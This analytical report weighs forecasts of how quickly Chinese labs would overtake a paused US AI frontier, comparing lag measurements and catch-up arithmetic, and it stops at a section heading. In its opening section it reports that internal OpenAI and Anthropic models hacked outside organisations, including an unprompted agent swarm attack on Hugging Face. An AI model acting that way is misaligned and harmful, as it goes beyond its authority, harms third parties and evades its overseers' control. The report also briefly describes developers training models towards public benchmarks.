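# How quickly a follower would overtake a paused US AI frontier: making and judging the forecasts

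## The question and the terms it needs

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models come from a few laboratories in the United States, and Chinese laboratories are some months behind. If the American laboratories stopped or slowed down, the Chinese ones could carry on, catch up and perhaps move ahead. An estimate of how long that would take is a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of what would happen if a particular event occurred, in this case a US stop or slowdown. Officials, company heads and analysts disagree widely about the timing, partly because they are not all forecasting the same thing.

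Opponents of a slowdown usually assume that China would soon overtake a paused US frontier. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026 (quoted by the think tank Center for American Progress in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months at most, so that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Sacks is in effect subtracting months of slowdown from months of lead, which works only if Chinese laboratories would keep their speed with no moving leader to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this assumption and concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think. Dario Amodei,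 chief executive of the US laboratory Anthropic, wants slower progress but accepts part of the worry. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), he holds that American companies can slow only as far as their lead over China allows. On that view, anyone who proposes a slowdown needs to know how large the lead is.

The dispute became practical in the second half of 2026. In July OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations. In the most serious case, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without being asked to. Both companies paused training on new models and largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards, the Center for American Progress reports. The same month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through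 international coordination, according to IFP, a US think tank. Amodei used the same word in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, which it later said came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Trump rejected any slowdown ("whoever wins AI wins"), and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found Congress divided and inactive. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the US would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium, and Bessent again stressed staying ahead of China, as Qi (2026) reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. Bessent held the same position in November, when he returned from Trump's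 meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said that US laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to Al Bayan's *ترامب وشي اتفقا على إبقاء قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي العسكري بيد البشر*. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

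### How laboratories make a frontier model

The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached by a given date. The public frontier is the highest level that any released model has reached by that date.

A new model begins with pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous dataset, mostly text and code. This gives it the general abilities that the later stages depend on. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes pre-training as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, inside software environments that score the result, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to high scores. ChinaTalk notes that frontier laboratories pay a premium for the newest environments,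 which sellers often offer more widely and far more cheaply some months later.

For both stages, researchers also run many experiments, which are small training runs that test a change of method before they use it in a large one. Models now do a growing share of this work. The extreme case would be recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

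Compute is the processing capacity that laboratories use to train, test and run models, and it limits all three activities. Anthropic, an interested party because it campaigns to stop China from getting American chips, calls compute the most important ingredient for frontier models. The other main ingredient is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that let a laboratory reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A laboratory that doubles its chips and halves the compute its methods need quadruples its effective compute.

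Capability does not rise in proportion to compute, though, because each step up takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. As ChinaTalk points out, US laboratories that gave up a large share of their compute would therefore lose less ground than one might expect. If, for example, each step needed four times the effective compute of the one before, a laboratory that gave up half its chips would immediately fall back half a step, because two is the square root of four. The loss would then grow over time, because fewer chips also mean fewer experiments.

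OpenAI and Anthropic lead among the American companies. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the others, chiefly Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, will find it hard to catch up. 80,000 Hours divides China's AI developers into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and a handful of start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Moonshot AI and MiniMax are also start-ups. Most of the Chinese companies publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) of their best models, so that anyone can download and run them. The leading American companies keep theirs closed.

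### Stating the question

Sacks gave a lag, which measures how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. Catch-up time is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower makes that progress as fast as the leader did. A forecaster has to settle six things before estimating catch-up time.

1. What stops: all training, some of the research compute, automated AI research, or only release?
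2. Who stops, and for how long?
3. Does the stopped level mean the best released model or the best internal one?
4. Who is the follower?
5. What counts as overtaking, on which measure and by what margin?
6. On what day does the clock start?

People use "slowdown" for at least three policies. A pause stops the leading US laboratories from training more capable models, so the frontier stays where it was when the pause began. Pacing slows frontier research without stopping it, for example by capping research compute. A release delay keeps finished models from the public for longer but does not restrict development. Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

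Anthropic's November measures combine a pause, pacing and a release delay. Anthropic postponed a pre-training run, which is a pause of one stage at one company. The pause is incomplete, since UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time. The second measure is closer to pacing. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that this waiting period could grow. The release delay applies to some newer models, which Anthropic is holding back from general release until its filters against misuse improve. A forecaster who models "the Anthropic slowdown" as a single event would have to decide which of these measures to count.

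Release delays should be considered separately because they can leave the actual frontier unaffected. ChinaTalk does not count them as pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before, and mtslive's *America First* also says that slower publication need not mean radically slower progress inside the laboratories. Release delays are also the form of restraint that has been practiced most. According to the Center for American Progress, during 2026 the US government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and it got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

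Whether one laboratory pauses or all of them do matters more than how long the pause lasts. In a passage that Lotz quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart. That is surely right about Anthropic's position among its rivals. But because those companies are so close, another would soon hold the frontier if Anthropic paused, and Chinese laboratories would hardly have gained on the United States. A pause across all the leading laboratories would need law or coordination, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecom analyst, told Qi that "no company will actually slow down", though they all want the others to.

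Whether China also pauses belongs in the condition too. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads Amodei's objection to a pause as being about American efforts stopping without China doing the same. If China joined a pause and kept to it, there would be no Chinese follower to forecast.

Most of the argument about losing the lead assumes an indefinite pause, but the pauses that have occurred lasted weeks, and Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two". If the Americans resume before the follower catches up, it doesn't overtake them, and the useful question becomes how much of the lead the pause used up.

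Internal models can be months ahead of released ones. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, according to Amodei, as reported in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If every US laboratory had stopped training in March, the public frontier would still have jumped in June, when the already finished model came out. A forecaster who had set the target at the best model publicly available in March would have set it too low. ChinaTalk adds two months to the measured US lead for a similar reason, because American companies often keep their strongest models internal while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are the writer's personal estimate, which nobody outside the companies can check closely.

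The distinction also affects the follower's speed. Followers gain from the leader's work through distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), copied methods, cheaper second-hand data and environments, hired staff and theft. This report calls all of these borrowing. A model the leader keeps to itself offers much less to borrow than one anybody can query, though a thief may still reach it.

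Most forecasts use "China" loosely to mean whichever Chinese laboratory catches up first, and the first of several will do so sooner than any one of them named in advance. If OpenAI and Anthropic paused but Meta or xAI did not, the nearest follower would be American rather than Chinese.

A forecast also needs definitions of parity and overtaking. Parity means that the follower matches the level at which the leader stopped; overtaking means that it exceeds that level by a stated margin on a stated measure. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks, "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" The current gap depends on the measure. Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which puts the overall performance gap between the top US and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent and finds that the two countries' models have traded places at the top of various rankings since early 2025. If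 topping a ranking counts as overtaking, China has already overtaken the US more than once, without a pause. 80,000 Hours, using dozens of tests, puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind. Kumari cites one measurement company's figures, in which Chinese models handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks it tracks at roughly a fifth of the American cost, while US models keep their advantage on the hardest work. People who need AI for different purposes could therefore reasonably disagree about which country is ahead. thezvi thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if the fear is that China would go on to push the frontier a long way and not merely reach it.

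The last term to define is the pause's starting date. Anthropic had planned to begin pre-training in November and moved the start to January. A share prospectus filed on 26 October mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and the headlines came on 30 November. Tech Trenches, a personal blog hostile to Anthropic's account of itself, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and that new versions of Fable and Mythos still went on sale on 9 November. A forecaster could defend several different days as the start of this pause, whereas a halt ordered by law would have a public date. The possible dates differ by weeks, which matters little if catching up takes two years but a good deal if it takes six months.

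### One question, three answers

A hypothetical case shows how much the wording alone can change the result. Suppose that on the day of the pause the best Chinese model scores 100 on some capability scale. The best released American model scores 107, and the same American laboratory has an internal model at 110 that it never releases. Chinese laboratories gain one point a month while there is a better released American model they can learn from, and half a point a month when there isn't. Overtaking means being one point ahead.

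The question is how long China would take to overtake the best American model that the public could use on the day of the pause. The target is a score of 108. China would take seven months to gain the first seven points and two months to gain the last one, so the answer is nine months.

If the question is instead how long China would take to overtake the best model the Americans had built by that day, the target is 111. The Chinese laboratories reach 107 after seven months and need another eight to gain the remaining four points, so the answer is fifteen months.

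If only the leading US laboratory pauses, China never overtakes the United States while the other laboratories' rates of improvement hold. A second American company has released a model at 106 and continues to improve and release models at a rate of one point a month. The Chinese laboratories keep their full speed because they always have a better model to learn from, but they stay six points behind.

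Chinese ability was the same in all three. Changing the start date would also change the figures. If the pause became public two months after it began and forecasters counted from the announcement, nine months would become seven. This wording might close most of these gaps: If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta all stop training more capable models on 1 January 2027 and do not resume, how many months later will a Chinese laboratory first release a model that scores at least one point higher on a named index than the best model, released or internal, that any of the five had on that day? Even then, somebody independent would have to test the internal models before the pause began.

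## Measuring how far followers are behind today

To measure a lag in months, an analyst scores the follower's best model and finds when the leader first reached that score. There is seldom an exact match, because scores jump from one release to the next. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) describes two ways to handle this in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Bracketing uses the US models just below and just above the follower's score, with the lower one giving the longest plausible lag and the higher one the shortest. The other method fits a trend line through each country's record-setting models and measures how many months apart the lines are at the follower's score. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they smooth out lucky releases, but concedes that they also hide a sudden break in trend. That is a drawback when a surprisingly good Chinese model has just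 come out and people want to know whether the trend has broken.

The research organisation Epoch AI calculates the lag for every day, not only release days. It takes the best Chinese model that day and counts the time since the best US model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag therefore keeps growing until a Chinese laboratory releases a better model. From 2023 to the end of 2025, it averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. But GPT-4 was an unusually hard target. It topped Epoch AI's index for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months.

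The method used to calculate the lag can change the result a good deal. Epoch AI measured how far models with published weights, called open-weight models, were behind the frontier from January to May 2026. It resampled its test data many times and counted an open model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. The average lag was four months under that lenient rule, and six months if the open model had to have the higher score outright. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the average score gap of eight points is about seven months of progress. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so people often use these figures for China too.

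### What the scores measure

Epoch's scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. Pupils who sat different exams can still be compared if one knows how hard each exam was. Epoch treats the models as pupils and the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as exams. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and a slope, a, which describes how sharply scores rise around that point. The predicted score is

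1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predictions come as close as possible to the results. No model has to take every test. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

The gap between two models' scores depends on the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose two models have capabilities of 145 and 155, and every benchmark has a slope of 0.2. On a benchmark of difficulty 150 they score 27 and 73 per cent, but on one of difficulty 130 they score 95 and 99 per cent. A gap of a few per cent may therefore mean that two models are close, or only that the test is too easy to separate them. The Stanford AI Index's 2.7 per cent is a gap in performance, and converting it to months requires knowing how fast the leader improves on the same measure. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*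 (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring all past models with one fixed set of benchmarks, since every benchmark is the product of a particular era.

The Intelligence Index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, averages test results using weights the firm chooses. In version 5, published in October 2026, knowledge work, coding, science and general ability count for a quarter each, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). scaling01 objects that such an index ignores each test's difficulty, and regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, modelled on the ECI, for comparing models from different years.

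Arena, a third kind of ranking, has users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. These votes are good evidence of what people like, but an attractive web page can win as many as a difficult proof.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Kimi K3 therefore showed no lag on those tests. In Arena's broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June.

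K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. Those models had come out 49 and 37 days earlier, so scaling01's bracket for the lag on that index is 1.2 to 1.6 months, while the trend lines give 2.9 months. On the ECI, K3 scored between GPT-5.3-Codex, released in early February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. The bracket there is 4.4 to 5.3 months, and the trend lines give 6.1 months.

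The two indexes disagree mostly because K3's skills were uneven. At the time, coding problems and agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps, made up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was very good at both. The ECI calculation also included FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks would not have revealed this weakness because it included no serious mathematics. It also had nothing on cybersecurity, and 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work.

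The ECI reading is the better of the two for a question about general capability, but its bracket is less precise than it looks. Epoch AI had not yet published a score for K3, so scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5 from preliminary results, with a 90 per cent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's scores, the top of that interval is level with GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, and the bottom is just below GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December. K3 could therefore have been anywhere from under three months to over seven months behind.

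### Tests that developers can prepare for

Laboratories can train their models towards public benchmarks, which makes the models look better than they are. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tried to allow for this when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It committed in advance to a set of benchmarks and ran nine of them across five domains, including two with non-public questions. It used a simpler version of item response theory, with a difficulty for each task but no slope, and gave the five domains equal weight. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

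On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about level with US models two months old. But DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 three to six months behind the frontier, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

CAISI's results differed greatly from test to test:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025, public) | 97% | 100% |
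| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond, public) | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench, not public) | 44% | 78% |

Training towards the public tests would produce this pattern, but so would the ceiling effect in the invented example, because no model can score far above one that already scores 97 per cent. The results don't show which explanation is right, but the harder tests are the better guide to the lag in either case.

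Chinese developers do not seem to exaggerate their results more than American ones. SPAR (2026), an AI safety research programme, found that developers' own scores averaged five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between the two countries. This comparison can reveal generous reporting, but not whether a model scores well because its developer trained it for the test. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do more of this training, since their models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so it thinks its own estimate of the gap may be too low.

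The October revision of the Artificial Analysis index supports Epoch's suspicion. IT之家 reports that the firm moved 60 per cent of the weight to private test sets or hidden answers, and that the gap between the leader and the best open model grew from three points to 12. The firm also gave more weight to agentic work, so hiding the tests and answers may not explain the whole increase.

### Cybersecurity

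The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in one domain, cyber, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The best open model was GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind, so the gap had narrowed.

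But GLM-5.2 had matched only models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

Kimi K3 had not repeated them by July. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. In a second test, the models had to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best US models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 was thus far behind US models at breaking into networks, even though it was ahead of them at building web pages. If the worry about a pause is that China would gain the most dangerous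 capabilities, the gap in cyber capabilities may matter more than the general one.

### Readings from autumn 2026

The newest figures conflict. In September Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind the frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier*. Mozilla used data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy.

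In October, state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. The Russian business site Inc. Russia attributes a figure of about 3 per cent to Bloomberg Intelligence, which had found 9 per cent in May and about 15 per cent earlier in the year. The gap narrowed partly because of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on the LiveBench ranking against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. On the new Artificial Analysis index, however, V4.1 Flash scored 32 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Because two respectable rankings can differ this much, a percentage alone is nearly useless for estimating a lag.

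In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. That figure is a conjecture rather than a measurement. The article starts from an estimate of three to six months, which it credits to Mozilla, and argues that tighter export controls and new obstacles to distillation could stretch the gap to nine. It also cites a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" from Epoch, but Epoch's Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured GLM-5.3 only on cybersecurity.

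The article does contain some evidence that the gap is widening. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. A month earlier, the leader scored 58 and K3.1 Pro scored 46. Most of the increase from 12 points to 18 therefore came from a better American model, whereas the earlier increase from three to 12 came largely from a change of test.

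The following table lists the measurements expressed in months. All are backward-looking lags, measured while US laboratories were still releasing better models, and none is a forecast of catch-up time.

| Measured or reported by | Follower | Scale | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model, 2023–2025 | ECI | 7 on average (4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open model, January–May 2026 | ECI | 4, or 6 on a stricter rule |
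| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five domains | About 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| Tom's Hardware, from Mozilla | Open models, September 2026 | METR task length | 4.4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese models, late 2026 | Dozens of tests | 6.5 |

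ChinaTalk also put the gap at six to seven months in December, which is a reasonable starting point for general capability. The lowest figures in the table come from an index that favoured K3's strengths and from a lenient rule for counting a match.

### A follower outside China

The French company Mistral can be placed on the same scale, but only with an older model. Mistral Medium 3, released on 7 May 2025, has an ECI of 134.9 in Epoch AI's data. The same data put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 in June 2024 and OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6 that September. Mistral's score falls between those two, which puts it roughly eight to ten and a half months behind the United States. It was also behind China, where DeepSeek-R1 had scored 139.3 in January 2025.

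The uncertainty is much larger than the bracket. The interval around Mistral's score runs from 124.9 to 136.5, and its lower end is slightly below the score of the original GPT-4, which was then 26 months old.

### Models the public cannot use

All these measurements date the US frontier by public releases or announcements. ChinaTalk's two extra months are meant to correct for that.

However, adding months to the lag can be wrong. A backward-looking lag depends on when the United States passed the follower's score, and Mythos was far above Kimi K3's: scaling01 estimates Mythos's ECI at 161, against 155.5 for K3. If one counts Mythos from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff could already use a version of it, the US had passed K3's level by then rather than by 5 March. That raises the lower end of K3's bracket only from 4.4 months to 4.7. To justify adding two months, one would have to know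 that OpenAI had finished the models nearest to K3's level about two months before releasing them. One would also have to subtract however long Moonshot held K3 back. scaling01 suggests that the more thorough safety testing at US laboratories might account for about a month.

Unreleased models matter more for the level a follower would have to reach. For almost five months before Moonshot announced K3, Anthropic had been using a model about five and a half points better, and scaling01 presumes that the successors, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, had finished training by then.

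## Turning today's lag into a catch-up date

To turn a lag into a catch-up time, a forecaster has to assume how fast the follower will improve from now on.

Suppose the follower's best model is G index points below a level that the leader has already reached. If the leader gained those points at a rate of L points a year, and the follower will gain F points a year, then

lag = G / L

catch-up time = G / F = lag × (L / F)

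A follower that improves as fast as the leader did will reach the paused frontier in a time equal to its current lag, but one that improves half as fast will take twice as long.

Kimi K3, for example, scores 157.3 on the ECI in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, somewhat above the preliminary 155.5. The trend line through the record-setting US models stood at 163.4 on 16 July, the day Moonshot announced K3. The gap was therefore 6.1 points, or 5.2 months at the US rate of 14 points a year. If the US frontier had frozen at 163.4 that day, Chinese laboratories gaining 14 points a year would have needed the same 5.2 months to reach it. They would have needed 6.1 months at 12 points a year and 10.5 months at seven.

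A recent jump by the leader can lengthen the catch-up time without changing the lag. Mythos Preview did this by adding several points to the gap Moonshot still had to close.

### The projection to Mythos's level

In the summer of 2026, scaling01 extended the Chinese trend lines to the estimated level of Mythos Preview, an ECI of 161. The months in this table run from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos.

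| Trend line | Reaches 161 | 90% interval | Months after Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's record-setting models | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 | 11 (8.7–14.4) |
| Moonshot AI | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 | 8.6 (7.1–10.6) |
| Zhipu | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 | 8.8 (6.6–12.5) |

scaling01 calls these months the forward-looking gap, but they are not the time remaining. Mythos was already more than three months old when K3 came out. Counted from K3's announcement, the March date is 7.7 months away and the December dates are a little over five. The 11 months are really the lag that China would have on the day it matched Mythos.

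The dates also conflict. China reaches a level as soon as its first laboratory does, so if Moonshot gets there in December, China cannot take until March. The likely cause is that the lines cover different periods. On Epoch AI's scores, the best Chinese model went from 139.7 in January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) to 157.3 in July 2026, which is about 12 points a year. Moonshot started later, at 140.6 in July 2025, and gained almost 17 points in the following year. Much of that speed comes from K3. Up to its previous record, Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, Moonshot had been gaining 13.5 points a year. scaling01's fitted rates are 13.8 points a year for Moonshot and 16.2 for Zhipu. Picking the two fastest laboratories after the fact also selects for luck, so the December dates are probably too early. The March date may be too late if the recent acceleration is real.

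The intervals understate the real uncertainty because they allow for error in the position of the Chinese line but not in Mythos's score. They fix that score at 161, while scaling01's own 90 per cent range for it is 158 to 166. At Moonshot's rate, the catch-up date would be 2.6 months earlier if the true score were 158 and 4.3 months later if it were 166.

They also leave out the scatter of individual models around the line. Epoch AI's projection of the US frontier includes this scatter. It refits the trend to 500 resampled versions of the data, then adds the typical distance between a new record-setting model and the line. The resulting range for 31 December 2026 is 166.2 to 176.3, or almost nine months of progress, while scaling01's interval for China spans less than six months. In addition, a laboratory reaches a level only when it releases a model. Moonshot's record-setting models have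 come out three to four months apart, so if the line crosses 161 in December, the model that reaches that level might not come out until February.

The Chinese models released in the weeks after K3 neither confirm nor refute the projection. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max (2 August) scored 156.4 and DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro (13 August) scored 155.2, both below K3, but a month without a new record is not unusual. Fable 5's score also rose, from the 160 scaling01 listed to 162.5 in the September data. If Mythos's score rose by the same amount, the target would be about 163.5, or 6.2 points above K3. At 13.8 points a year, Moonshot would still reach that score in late December.

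A better test would be Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model in November, but Tom's Hardware gives only its Artificial Analysis score. The formula scaling01 worked out for converting such scores to the ECI was made before Artificial Analysis changed its index in October. Even on the old index, the formula's 80 per cent confidence range for K3 was 154.5 to 162, which spans more than six months of progress.

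### When both sides keep moving

Reaching Mythos's level would not put China ahead, because the American laboratories would have moved on by then. To catch a moving leader, the follower has to be faster, and the gap closes only at the difference between the two rates:

time to crossing = G / (F − L)

If F is no larger than L, the lines never cross.

This is why scaling01 finds a crossing on one index and none on the other. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese laboratories had been improving faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. If those trends continue, Moonshot would pass Anthropic in February 2027 and China would pass the United States late that year. On the ECI, Anthropic had been improving fastest, at 25 points a year, or 18.1 without Mythos. Zhipu, at 16.2, and Moonshot, at 13.8, would not catch it at those rates.

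Part of the difference could arise because the Artificial Analysis index has a maximum of 100, which leaves a leader near the top less room to gain. scaling01 tested this by stretching the scale near its ends, and the two Chinese laboratories still reached higher peak speeds. Other possible reasons are distillation, the small number of models, and that the index was made up of well-known tests that are easy to train for. scaling01 suspects a combination, and that the laboratories are really catching up only in particular domains and tasks. That seems right, because an advance in general capability should have shown up on the ECI too.

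The forecast of a crossing in February looks less plausible now. scaling01 fitted the lines to an older version of the index. On the revised version, Moonshot was 18 points behind in November and would have to close that gap in about three months.

Forecasts of when a follower will overtake a moving frontier are fragile because they depend on a small difference between two uncertain rates. In July, Zhipu's best model scored 152 on the ECI and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1. Zhipu's trend is 16.2 points a year and OpenAI's is 14.3, so Zhipu would take 4.7 years to close the nine-point gap. If Zhipu's true rate were two points higher, it would take 2.3 years, and if it were two points lower, Zhipu would never catch up. If OpenAI had stopped at 161.1, Zhipu would catch up in 6.7 months at its estimated rate, 5.9 months at the higher rate and 7.6 months at the lower one. A forecast for a paused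 frontier is therefore much less sensitive to errors in the trend, provided that the trend continues.

### A frontier frozen at GPT-6 Astra

The following example is arithmetic, not a published forecast. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167 on one edition of the ECI, and K3's preliminary score is 155.5. If the US frontier froze at Astra's level, a follower starting from K3's score would have 11.5 points to gain. That would take 10 months at Moonshot's rate of 13.8 points a year, or 8.5 months at Zhipu's 16.2. Counting from K3's release in July 2026, China would reach parity between early April and mid-May 2027. Overtaking by one point would take another three to four weeks at the same rates.

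However, the two scores come from different editions of the index. Epoch AI fits all its scores together, so new data can shift a model's score even if nobody has retested that model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 rather than 167, and K3 had risen to 157.3 by September. These scores reduce the gap to 8.7 points.

The Astra and K3 scores still come from different editions, but we can partly correct for this by comparing each with GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both. Sol scores 162 in Lee's edition and 161.1 in the September data. Astra is four points above Sol in Lee's edition, and K3 is 3.7 points below Sol in the September data, so the gap between Astra and K3 is about 7.7 points.

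| Scores used | Gap in points | Months at 13.8 a year | Months at 16.2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra 167, K3 155.5 | 11.5 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| Astra 166, K3 157.3 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Both measured against GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

The last row is the most consistent, and it moves parity forward to between early January and early February 2027. This change of about three months comes entirely from revised scores, since neither laboratory became any faster. Lee's scores are rounded to whole points, and each point of error moves the date by three to four weeks. At the slower rate of 12 points a year for China as a whole, 7.7 points would take 7.7 months.

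All these times run from July, when K3 came out. A forecaster counting from Astra's release in early September would subtract about a month and a half, assuming Chinese laboratories kept improving between releases.

When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the task length that METR measures. If that still holds, the 7.7-point gap between the models corresponds to tasks about three times as long.

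Anyone who repeats this calculation should take both scores from the same edition of the index, especially now that Epoch AI has changed the statistical method behind it to get better-justified uncertainty estimates (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new scores are sensitive to how perfect results are treated, according to Tim H (2026) in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. No finite capability on the index's S-shaped curve predicts a score of exactly 100 per cent, so somebody has to choose a slightly lower number to replace it. That choice probably matters most for the strongest models, which set the target.

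The follower's rate is a larger source of uncertainty. Dividing the gap by 13.8 or 16.2 assumes that Chinese laboratories would keep improving that fast after the Americans stopped. They achieved those rates while American laboratories kept releasing better models, which gave them something to learn from and a reason to hurry. If a pause halved the rate from the start, the 5.7 to 6.7 months in the last row would become 11.4 to 13.4. The trend lines cannot show whether that would happen, because American laboratories never stopped for long during the years the data cover.

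## How much of the follower's progress depends on the leader

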